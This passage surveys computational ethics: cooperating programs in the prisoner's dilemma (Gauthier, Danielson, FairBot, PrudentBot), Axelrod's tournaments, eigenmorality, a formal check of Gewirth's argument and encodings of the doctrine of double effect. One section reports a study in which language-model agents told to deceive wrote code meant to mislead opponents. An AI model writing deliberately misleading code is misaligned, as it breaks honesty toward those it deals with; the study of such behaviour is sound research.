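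Danielson used approximations to get around the problem. According to the encyclopedia, he wrote a version of Gauthier's agent that cooperates with its own copy, though it still cannot make a move against some other opponents. One simple way to get this result is for the program to check first whether its opponent's text matches its own. It cooperates if the texts match and runs the opponent's program only if they differ.

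He then asked why a rational agent should cooperate with someone who would cooperate anyway. His reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player would return cooperation and punish defection. The table gives the row player's payoff in each match, with Gauthier's payoffs multiplied by three.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
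| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator (Gauthier) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator (Danielson) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Danielson's reciprocal cooperator wins. Its whole lead over Gauthier's agent comes from the first column, where it defects against the one player that cooperates with everyone. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) compares the two agents to merchants. Gauthier's merchant sells to everyone at a fair price, while Danielson's charges a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

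### Is the winner a moral agent or a monster?

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster", but this criticism is difficult to defend within his own theory. He had recommended the conditional cooperator because having that disposition benefits the agent, and in this table the reciprocal cooperator's disposition benefits the agent more. He could appeal to his proviso against bettering oneself by making others worse off, since the unconditional cooperator gets 0 against the reciprocal cooperator and would have got 1 if both had defected. But he would then need to give the Foole a reason to obey the proviso when breaking it is to the Foole's advantage.

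Philipps reports that Danielson also defended his agent on moral grounds, by considering what happens to a society over time. The payoffs in the table support his argument. In a society of conditional cooperators, everyone gets 2, including any unconditional cooperators, so the number of unconditional cooperators can drift upwards. Once they are more than half the population, a new defector averages more than 2 by exploiting them. In a society of reciprocal cooperators, an unconditional cooperator gets 0 and soon disappears, and a defector never finds anyone to exploit.

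Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Applied to people, the policy is to get rid of the careless so that swindlers have nobody to swindle, and he thinks no decent state could adopt it. Another weakness in Danielson's defence is that his agents can communicate and copy one another's principles, so the trusting players could learn to cooperate conditionally instead. That would also deprive the defectors of victims, without anyone having to cheat.

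According to Elder, Danielson took the mark of morality to be impartial self-constraint. The reciprocal cooperator passes up the extra point it could get by cheating a partner who has already committed to cooperating. But it restrains itself only with partners who can make it do so, whereas a moral rule against cheating is meant above all to protect people who can't make others restrain themselves.

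The winner also depends on the game. In Chicken, which Danielson also studied, the worst outcome is for both players to defect. In Philipps's example, two Dutch farmers must strengthen a dike before a storm. Either can do the job alone, but each would rather the other did it. A farmer does best to do all the work if the neighbour will certainly refuse, and to stay in bed if the neighbour will certainly do it. So the successful player gives in to tough players and takes advantage of soft ones. Few people would call that a virtue, but the method that supports reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma supports it here.

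### Programs that compare source code

In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had each found a way to avoid the endless loop. Their program doesn't run its opponent at all. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. (A program can contain a complete description of its own text by a standard trick.)

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz generalized this idea as program equilibrium. Players choose programs instead of moves, and each program can read the others. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. With the payoffs in the table, Ann and Ben get 2 each if both submit the matching program. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a game played only once, without changing the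 payoffs or penalizing broken promises.

This cooperation is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a single irrelevant comment in one program's code makes two such programs defect against each other. Similarly, two people who held the same principle but worded it differently would defect against each other. As an account of morality, this leaves out the reason for cooperating, because each program's choice depends on the exact text of the other program and not on what that program does.

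### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Arithmetic can express such claims because programs and proofs can both be coded as numbers. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects if there is none. As long as the axioms prove only truths, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

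Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots always cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems just as likely that both would find no proof and defect.

1. Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other.
2. Suppose there were a proof of P. Each FairBot would then have a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and P would be true.
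3. Step 2 uses only facts about how the programs work, so arithmetic itself proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that whenever arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P.
5. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The fourth step is surprising because arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only when it can already prove P, though one might expect it to prove this for any statement. The proof of the theorem works by constructing a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P".

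1. Suppose L is provable. Arithmetic can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable.
2. L together with "L is provable" gives P, so P is provable too.
3. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if L is provable, then P.
4. That is exactly what L says, so we have just proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect is more trusting than FairBot, but two of them will both defect. The proof uses Löb's theorem as in the argument about FairBot, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Between these programs, giving strangers the benefit of the doubt has a worse result than demanding proof of their good intentions, though it sounds kinder.

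FairBot cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. A more practical version could search only proofs up to a certain length, so that it always finishes. The 2016 paper on bounded agents extends Löb's theorem to cover such programs, but the search could still take impossibly long.

Barasz and colleagues prefer a second program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. It looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger system that assumes ordinary arithmetic is consistent, because ordinary arithmetic can't prove that FairBot will fail to find a proof. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. Replacing Danielson's conditional cooperator with FairBot and his reciprocal cooperator with PrudentBot leaves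 every payoff in the match table unchanged.

They also prove that PrudentBot needs the extra check. FairBot and an unconditional cooperator both provably cooperate with a program like PrudentBot, so to treat them differently, it has to check how they would act towards another program, not only towards itself.

Barasz and colleagues argue that PrudentBot is not a monster. Their example is a person with a cold who could stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This can be written as a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the person should repay the virus by going out and spreading it.

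The example shows that we can't owe cooperation to everything that fits the description of an unconditional cooperator, but not that we may cheat a trusting neighbour. The neighbour and the virus have the same place in the table, but the neighbour's interests count and the virus's don't. Barasz and colleagues say that if we cared about viruses as much as about our healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. But then the modeller must decide whose interests count before the program runs, and PrudentBot's rule does nothing to protect the trusting. Gauthier wanted a morality that restrains people whatever their payoffs are.

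No program is best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every other program but not with X. Barasz and colleagues also point out that in games with several cooperative outcomes, programs like theirs face a bargaining problem that proof doesn't solve. For example, a proof that two FairBots in adjoining flats will cooperate doesn't settle which of them should play the piano on Tuesday.

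### Repeated games and Tit for Tat

Players who meet repeatedly can cooperate without reading each other's code. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1, while a lone defector earned 5 and the other player 0. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever its opponent did in the previous round.

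Tit for Tat never scores more than its opponent in a match. Over ten rounds it scores 9 points against a constant defector, which scores 14. But two Tit for Tats score 30 each, compared with 10 each for two constant defectors. Axelrod concluded that successful programs are nice, meaning they never defect first, and that they retaliate promptly and forgive quickly.

*A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about a reconstruction of Axelrod's second tournament, describes a later rerun with more than 250 strategies, some of them trained by machine learning, in which Tit for Tat did not win. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Artificial Morality*, points out that Tit for Tat's success shows that it is an equilibrium, meaning it is rational to play if enough others do, but that a repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria. The tournament therefore can't replace an argument about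 which equilibrium people ought to follow.

According to Elder, Gauthier and Danielson denied that Tit for Tat was moral, because a player with no interest in anyone else would use it for its own gain. Philipps thinks they drew the line too sharply, since morality grew partly out of reciprocity. Both views could be right. A shopkeeper who is honest only with regular customers has learned something useful about honesty, but we learn more about him from how he treats a tourist who is unlikely to return.

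### Language models as authors of the programs

Until recently people wrote all the programs for these games by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write them. They first tested whether models could understand such code, using 239 existing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the meaningful names in the code with random strings. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

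In the main experiment, two agents, both running the model Kimi K2, each wrote a program to play ten rounds of a game. They then saw the score and the opponent's code, wrote new programs, and repeated this ten times. There were three kinds of agent, which differed only in their instructions. The first was told to maximise its own payoff, the second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the third to use deception where it helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of that colour.

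The deceptive agents were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two kinds and wrote mostly defensive programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' code became simpler over time and settled on variants of Tit for Tat. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of writing. After that, the agents relied more on what had already happened, so the transparency that makes program equilibrium possible mattered less than the theory suggests.

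Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, in which more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, which overstates the result, because in a true program equilibrium no other program would do better, and the simulation compared only three sets of instructions. The models' training data also probably included a good deal about Tit for Tat, as the researchers acknowledge. The cooperative agents cooperated because the researchers told them to, so the experiment tests whether following that instruction leaves an agent much worse off. This is close to Gauthier's question to the Foole, and the answer in the prisoner's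 dilemma was encouraging.

None of this work carries out the proofs that FairBot needs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the FairBot argument and uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code. These models can misread the code, and then FairBot's guarantee against exploitation no longer holds.

### Eigenmorality

Tournaments rank programs by payoff, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in *Eigenmorality* (2014) to rank them by how morally they behave. He starts by defining moral people as those who cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. This definition is circular, but so is the idea behind Google's PageRank, that a web page is important if important pages link to it, and the same mathematical method solves both. In Aaronson's version, every player starts with one credit.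 The method then recalculates each player's credits by adding up how well they treated each of the others, weighted by the others' current credits, and repeats this until the proportions stop changing. The final scores are the principal eigenvector of the table of who cooperated with whom.

Three players each play a long repeated game against each of the others and against a copy of themselves. The table shows how often the row player cooperates with the column player, ignoring Tit for Tat's opening move against the defector.

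| | Always cooperate | Tit for Tat | Always defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Aaronson and his student Tyler Singer-Clark defined two versions of the score. The first, eigenjesus, uses the numbers unchanged. The constant defector earns nothing, so its score drops to zero after one step. How the others treat it then has no effect on their scores, so they tie.

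The second version, eigenmoses, uses a scale from −1 to 1, so each 0 in the table becomes −1. After one step the credits are 3 for the constant cooperator, 1 for Tit for Tat and −3 for the defector. After two steps they are 1, 7 and −1, because Tit for Tat earns credit for defecting against the defector, whose score is now negative, while the constant cooperator loses credit for cooperating with it. The proportions settle at 1, 2 and −1. Applying the rule to these scores gives the constant cooperator 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, Tit for Tat 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the defector −2, so every score doubles and the proportions stay the same.

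| Player | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 2 |
| Always defect | 0 | −1 |

The players did the same things whether the scale started at 0 or at −1, but the choice of scale determines whether punishing wrongdoers counts as admirable. That choice is a moral judgement, as Aaronson agrees, so no version of the score can be the ultimate basis of morality.

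*Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* (Singer-Clark, 2014) applied both scores to a larger tournament, and Aaronson reports the results. On eigenjesus, the constant cooperator came first and the constant defector last, as the mathematics guarantees. Tit for Tat was in the middle, below its more generous variants. On eigenmoses, the constant defector was last again, although the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. Tit for Two Tats, which waits for two defections before it retaliates, came first. Tit for Tat came sixth, and the constant cooperator finished below the median.

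Aaronson thinks these rankings fit most people's intuitions fairly well. He also answers the objection that the programs weren't trying to be moral. They weren't trying to maximise their payoffs either, he says, because they only follow their code, and both descriptions are our interpretations. That is fair, but it means the score measures only conduct, so a program that cooperates to set up a later betrayal looks perfectly moral until it betrays.

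A player's score also depends on who else is in the tournament. *Calculate Morality Metrics*, a page from the documentation of a software library for these tournaments, gives an example with the same three players and a fourth, Grudger, which always defects against a player that has defected against it. With Grudger included, Tit for Tat's eigenmoses score falls from twice the constant cooperator's to about 1.6 times, although Tit for Tat treats the original players the same way.

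In *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023) consider this the most serious fault of the method. They instead average a player's behaviour over every possible opponent that reacts only to the previous move. One of their four measures is reciprocity, the long-run chance that a player repeats the opponent's last move. Tit for Tat scores 1, but a constant cooperator and a constant defector both score one half, since a random opponent cooperates with each of them half the time on average. A measure of long-run cooperation separates those two but does not capture fairness. In their calculations, higher scores on all four measures go with lower payoffs, which seems to contradict Axelrod. This is probably due to the choice of opponents, since a player drawn at random is as likely to reward defection as to punish it, and treating it well therefore gains little.

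### A loyal majority

Aaronson himself describes a case in which eigenmorality does worse. Suppose that 98 per cent of players are always nice to one another and always cruel to the other 2 per cent, whom they recognise by a trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2 per cent are nice to each other and cruel in return. Under eigenmoses, each member of the majority scores 1 and each member of the minority scores −1. Under eigenjesus, the minority's scores shrink to zero. A gang that was loyal to its own members and robbed everyone else would therefore be rated virtuous if it was big enough.

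The computer scientist Luca Trevisan made a related point in the comments on Aaronson's post. The scores can't distinguish a crime syndicate that most people shun because of its crimes from an equally large ethnic minority that most people shun out of prejudice. In both cases two groups defect against each other, and the table doesn't record which group started it.

Aaronson accepted this as perhaps the most glaring problem and suggested defining a moral agent as one who starts defecting only against those it has good reason to believe are immoral. He expected that some such definition could match most people's judgements within the limited world of these tournaments. He denied having claimed that the majority is always right, or that the method could settle real disputes such as the one over abortion.

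The repair handles his own example if the majority started the cruelty. Assuming that the majority are moral and the minority immoral leads to a contradiction, because the minority never defected first and so must be moral. The only consistent answer is that the majority are immoral, however large the majority is.

The definition handles a feud less well. Suppose two families have each started some of the fights, each knows the other's record, and nobody remembers who started the first. If the first family is moral, the second was wrong to attack it and is immoral, which justifies the first family's attacks. The same reasoning works with the families reversed, so the definition allows either answer. If the tie goes to the larger family, the result again depends on numbers. Most people would say that both families are in the wrong, but the definition excludes that answer. If both were immoral,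 each would have attacked only immoral people, and so both would be moral.

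## What have computer checks found in other moral arguments?

Gauthier tried to show that a moral disposition benefits the person who has it. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth attempted something stronger. He argued that anyone who acts, and yet denies that other people have rights, contradicts themselves. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, tells every agent to respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as their own. Ann, like anyone else who acts, is supposed to reason as follows:

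1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them, so other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has this right.

Even Beyleveld (2011), a leading defender of Gewirth's claim, acknowledges in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* that it has met with "widespread scepticism". Step 5 is the easiest to doubt. A goalkeeper who wants to save a penalty may need the striker to shoot badly, but it doesn't follow that the striker ought to. A defender of Gewirth can reply that the goalkeeper could give up her aim, while Ann can't stop needing freedom as long as she acts. But it doesn't follow from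 Ann's having a permanent need that anyone else has a duty to meet it.

### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded the argument in Isabelle, the theorem prover that Singh used for Kant. They built three things on top of the prover's own logic:

- **Conditional obligations.** A deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones has formulas that mean "S ought to be the case, given T". It can handle duties that arise only because someone has broken another duty.
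- **Points of view.** David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "here" explains why "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call such sentences a priori, and use them for what every agent must accept from their own perspective.
- **Quantifiers over purposes and properties.** Step 3 needs these, because it says "any purpose at all".

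They define a right as an obligation, so Ann has a right to her freedom if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with it. The proof uses nine axioms, which the table states in words.

| Axiom | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Whoever acts for a purpose regards it as good | Gewirth |
| Whatever someone needs for a good purpose is also good for them | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
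| Anyone could have freedom and well-being, and anyone could lack them (two axioms) | Needed because this logic allows no duty to do what is impossible or unavoidable |
| Anyone who is an agent is an agent from every perspective | Added |
| Seeking the good: any possible state ought to obtain, given that it is a priori good for someone | Added |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Added, with support from Gewirth's text |
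| Somebody interferes with a state exactly when it is not actually possible | Added |

Isabelle verifies the whole proof in under a second. Nitpick, the search program that Singh also used, found a small model in which all the axioms are true, so they are consistent. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that the provers helped fix some minor issues in Gewirth's argument, and that the steps of the formal proof correspond to his.

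### A right to lose one's freedom

The correspondence is weaker than it looks because the axiom about seeking the good implies far more than its name suggests. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller don't discuss this, but it follows in a few steps.

1. In Carmo and Jones's logic, "S ought to be the case, given T" is true only if S and T can hold together.
2. Whether S is a priori good for Ann doesn't vary from one possible situation to another. If it holds in any of them, it holds in all.
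3. The axiom says that every possible S ought to be the case, given that S is a priori good for Ann.
4. So every possible S is a priori good for Ann, and for everybody else.

Another axiom says that Ann could lack freedom and well-being. Lacking them is therefore a priori good for her too, and the same steps in the rest of the proof that give her a right to freedom also give her a right to lack both. Nitpick found no inconsistency because this logic allows conflicting obligations.

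The same defect makes Gewirth's starting point unnecessary. The proof, as printed in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GewirthArgument*, assumes that Ann acts for a purpose and derives that the purpose is good, but it never uses either statement again. It derives the goodness of freedom from the added axiom, so it would give even a stone the same right if the model's individuals included stones.

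A small change to the axiom repairs this: *if* a possible state is a priori good for someone, then it ought to obtain. The proof must then show that Ann's freedom is good for her, which it can do as Gewirth does. Ann acts, so she is an agent from every perspective, and from every perspective she therefore has some purpose that she regards as good and needs freedom to achieve. The conclusion follows again, but now only agents get the right, and nothing gives Ann a right to lose her freedom.

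The repaired proof still doesn't answer the objection about the goalkeeper and the striker. Its logic doesn't assign an "ought" to any particular person. The axiom goes directly from "good for Ann" to "ought to be the case", and the logic can't express the sceptic's position that Ann ought to protect her freedom while Ben has no duty to protect it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have a reason for this choice, since Gewirth held that the duty at this stage isn't addressed to any particular person. But a sceptic would want separate operators for what Ann ought to do given her aims and what Ben ought to do, and an explicit premise connecting them.

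The missing distinction also explains why step 6 is so easy. In the first version of the theorem, each agent claims the right only for themselves. In a stronger version, which the two added in 2019 to their *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), each agent also grants it to every other agent. They say that the move from "I" to everyone is purely logical, as Gewirth wanted. That is true only because the added axiom already covers everyone, so whatever is a priori good for Ann ought to be the case from Ben's perspective too.

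The axiom about interference is also strong. If an earthquake makes Ann's well-being impossible, the axiom implies that somebody is interfering with it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried a weaker version that holds only from each speaker's perspective. With that version, the provers could neither prove nor refute the argument.

### Repairing an argument or reporting it

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the general method behind this work in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019). They start with a rough formula for each sentence and use a prover to check whether the conclusion follows. Usually it doesn't, so they change a formula, add a definition or an unstated premise, or switch to another logic, and check again. Each change also alters their reading of the text, because they judge the formula for one sentence by whether the whole argument works. They compare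 this to the hermeneutic circle, the idea that a reader understands the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts.

They also adopt the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to make the best sense of what a speaker says. They apply it by assuming from the outset that the conclusion follows and discarding any formal version in which it doesn't. They therefore can't discover that an argument is invalid, but they can discover what someone would have to add to make it valid. This is useful if readers treat the additions as the result.

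Some of the additions reflect what Gewirth thought. He wrote that if I ought to do something, I also ought to be free to do it and others ought not to prevent me, which is close to the axiom that what ought to be the case ought to be possible. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller quote no such passage for the premise about seeking the good. They call it implicit, and the weakest premise they could find that makes the proof work. Critics reject the step it covers, so adding it is better described as repairing the argument than as reporting it, and the issue it fixes isn't minor.

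Their method is meant to exclude inconsistent premises, circular arguments and unnecessary premises, and they accept Peregrin and Svoboda's rule that a good formula must not make bad arguments valid. The printed proof fails two of these tests. Its first premise, that Ann acts, is unnecessary. Deleting it and running Isabelle again would have shown this in seconds. The proof's axioms also validate the bad argument "Ann could lose her freedom, so she has a right to lose it."

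The proof shows that anyone who accepts the nine axioms must accept the conclusion. But Gewirth claimed that any agent who denies the conclusion contradicts themselves, which would require that no agent can deny any of the axioms. Isabelle can't test that, because the programmers declare the axioms to be a priori. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend Gewirth, but *Safety without alignment* (2023), which credits them with the formal check, proposes to rely on his principle as binding for any human or artificial general intelligence. A machine that rejected the axiom about seeking the good would not contradict itself, so the proof would give it no reason to follow the principle.

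### The doctrine of double effect

Gewirth's argument is about who has rights. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, is about when someone may cause harm. It applies to acts that have both a good effect and a bad one. Di Nucci quotes a standard version from 1949 by Joseph Mangan, on which such an act is permissible if four conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good or at least indifferent.
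2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine with the trolley problem. Pulling the lever seems to meet all four conditions, but pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body seems to fail the third.

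Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote logic programs for six such cases in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. Each program works out the consequences of every available action, discards any action that involves intentional killing, and selects the remaining action with the fewest deaths.

| Case | What saves the five | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | The trolley turns onto a side track where a man is standing | Permitted |
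| Footbridge | A man pushed from a bridge stops the trolley | Forbidden |
| Loop | A man on a looping side track slows the trolley | Forbidden |
| Man in front | A heavy object slows the trolley, which hits a man in front of it | Permitted |
| Trapdoor | A lever drops a man into the trolley's path | Forbidden |
| Falling bridge | A lever drops a bridge into its path, with a man on it | Permitted |

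These verdicts match what most people said in surveys by John Mikhail. Pereira and Saptawijaya set out to reproduce those answers, so the match isn't independent evidence for the doctrine.

The programs contain no representation of what anyone intends. They attach a label to each way the story can end, either `i_kill` for an intentional killing or `ni_kill` for an unintentional one. In the switch case the rule is

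`end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- turn_side, kill(N)`

so any death that follows from turning the trolley is unintentional because the programmers wrote it that way. They did better with the other five cases. There a killing is intentional if the thing that stops or slows the trolley is human, and unintentional if it is an inanimate object. This rule is a real attempt to say what a means is, and it correctly distinguishes the trapdoor from the falling bridge.

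### The switch, the footbridge and the loop

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) represents intention explicitly, using a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes and intends at a given time. If an agent knows it is in a certain situation and correctly believes that it ought to save two people in that situation, it intends to save them. The paper also requires that the agent would rather not have been in the situation at all, but the formal version omits this condition because it is hard to compute.

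The other clauses closely follow Mangan's. To test whether a harm is a means, they delete every formula that mentions the victim. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means, and otherwise it was a side effect. (The printed formula seems to keep what mentions the victim and delete the rest, but the explanation next to it says the opposite.)

In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version of the trolley cases, two people are on the main track and a third is on the side track or the bridge. Each death counts as −1, and the net gain must be more than 0.5. The table shows how the clauses apply. They ran the switch and footbridge cases but not the loop, so the answers for the loop come from applying their definitions by hand.

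| Clause | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The act is not forbidden in itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The net gain is more than 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent intends to save the two | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent does not intend the third person's death | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The death is not a means | Yes | No | No |
| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In the switch case, the trolley still turns away from the two people if nobody is on the side track. In the footbridge case, removing the third person leaves nobody to push, so the trolley keeps going. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the main one, so the trolley kills the two if nobody is there to block it.

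Contrary to the verdict on the loop, diverting the trolley strikes most moral philosophers as permissible, according to a report by Otsuka that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite. Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to explain this judgment. She distinguishes doing something in order to bring about an effect from doing it because the effect will occur. In her example, a host gives a party in order to have fun, but only because the guests will feel indebted and help clean up. The host doesn't give the party in order to make them feel indebted. Similarly, someone may divert the trolley to remove the first threat to the five, and be willing to do so only because the man will stop it from coming round again.

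Pereira and Saptawijaya encode this with two further labels, one for hitting a man who was already on the loop and one for hitting a man whom the agent pushed there. Only the second counts as intentional killing, so the program permits diverting the trolley towards a man who is already there. But Kamm's distinction is about the agent's reasons, which the labels don't record. The program gives the same verdict whether the agent hates the man and diverts the trolley in order to hit him, or would be glad to see him jump clear.

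Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version also covers triple effect. It can't while it contains the clause about means, because that clause forbids the loop, which triple effect permits. Dropping the clause would permit the loop, but it would also permit the footbridge, because the table shows no other difference between the two cases. The intention operator was supposed to capture the core of the doctrine, but it doesn't separate these cases, because nothing in the encoding makes an agent who pushes a man in front of a trolley intend that the trolley hit him. To follow Kamm, they would need to represent the agent's plan in enough detail to show which events the agent is aiming at.

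### What if Ann intends only that Carla seem dead?

Suppose a kidnapper will free two hostages once he believes Carla is dead. Ann shoots and kills Carla, and the hostages go free. Ann says she intended only for Carla to seem dead, and would have been delighted if Carla had got up unharmed an hour later. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the same point about a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The bomber's plan would also work if the civilians only seemed dead until the war was over.

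If Ann is right, the doctrine permits almost any killing, because few plans require the victim's death itself. The natural answer is that Ann can't separate Carla's death from what she intends, because the two are too close. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, and they haven't agreed on how close a death must be to what someone intends for the two to be inseparable.

In Pereira and Saptawijaya's first programs, the programmer has to label the killing as intentional or unintentional. Under the rule from the footbridge case, the killing is intentional because a human being brings about the rescue. Under the rule from the switch case, it is unintentional because the shot that kills someone also saves the hostages. Ann's claim is about which label is right, but the programmer has to choose the label before the program runs.

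Their later system, described in Saptawijaya and Pereira's *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, replaces the labels with a test of whether the goal would have failed if the harm had not happened. If so, the harm was a means. This allows the verdict to depend on what the agent knew. In one example, fog hides that the side track is a loop. On the agent's information, the five would have been saved even if the trolley had hit nobody, so diverting it is permissible. Once the fog lifts, the agent knows that the five would not have been saved if the trolley had hit nobody, so the harm counts as a means.

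For Ann, the result depends on how the programmer models the causes, even when her state of mind and the kidnapper's behaviour stay the same. If the shot causes Carla's death, and her death makes her look dead, then the kidnapper would not have been fooled without the death. The death is therefore a means, and the program forbids the shot. If the wound separately causes both the death and the appearance, the program can remove the death and keep the appearance. The death is then a side effect, and the program permits the shot.

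Another example relies on an extreme redescription of the act. An agent pushes a heavy cart in front of the trolley without knowing that a man is inside. To excuse the agent under triple effect, the program checks whether the man would have escaped if the agent had not pushed *him*. He would not have, because the agent pushed the cart. The excuse is reasonable for someone who didn't know about the man, but the check doesn't use the agent's ignorance, so it would also excuse an agent who chose the cart because the man inside made it heavier.

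In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's encoding, Ann's claim about her intentions holds, but her act fails the clause about means. Her claim holds because she believes she ought to free the hostages and nothing implies that she intends Carla's death. The logic's design also supports her claim, since it doesn't let a programmer replace one description with another inside a person's thoughts. Her act fails the clause about means because deleting every formula about Carla also deletes the shot, and without the shot the hostages aren't freed.

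Most people would agree with this result, but the test reaches it by checking whether Ann needed Carla, rather than whether she needed Carla's death. Suppose that Carla agrees to take a drug that makes her look dead for an hour and gives her a headache. The headache does nothing to help the hostages, but the test still deletes Carla, finds that nobody is rescued, and classifies the headache as a means. If a headache counts as a bad effect, the encoding forbids the plan, however many lives it would save. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and note that it works badly when two events involve the same objects.

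A programmer can also avoid the conviction by leaving Carla's name out of the formulas about the shot. Suppose the programmer writes that Ann fires at an upstairs window, that a shot at this window will convince the kidnapper, and, separately, that Carla is behind it. Deleting the formula that mentions Carla then leaves the shot and the rescue intact, so her death counts as a side effect.

The footbridge case raises the same problem as unusual cases like Ann's. Someone who pushes the man off the footbridge can also say that the plan needed only a heavy body on the track and that the man's death contributed nothing. Both encodings still forbid the push, because they treat using a person as if it were using that person's death. In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn proposed revising the doctrine in roughly this way, so that it would count against deliberately involving people in a plan in ways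 that one foresees will harm them. Quinn's principle may be better, but Mangan's third condition is about the harm, so a program that tests whether a person is used is closer to Quinn's principle than to Mangan's.

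## What is left of a moral theory when it becomes a reward for a learning machine?

The programmers of the trolley cases wrote down conditions that an act had to meet. In reinforcement learning, a programmer instead writes a formula for a reward, and the machine finds out by trial and error which acts earn it. At each step the machine, or agent, observes a state, chooses an action and receives a number. It gradually learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, and tries to collect the largest total reward over time. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent keeps a table of estimates. Q(s, a) is the total it expects from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as it can afterwards. After every step it corrects one entry:

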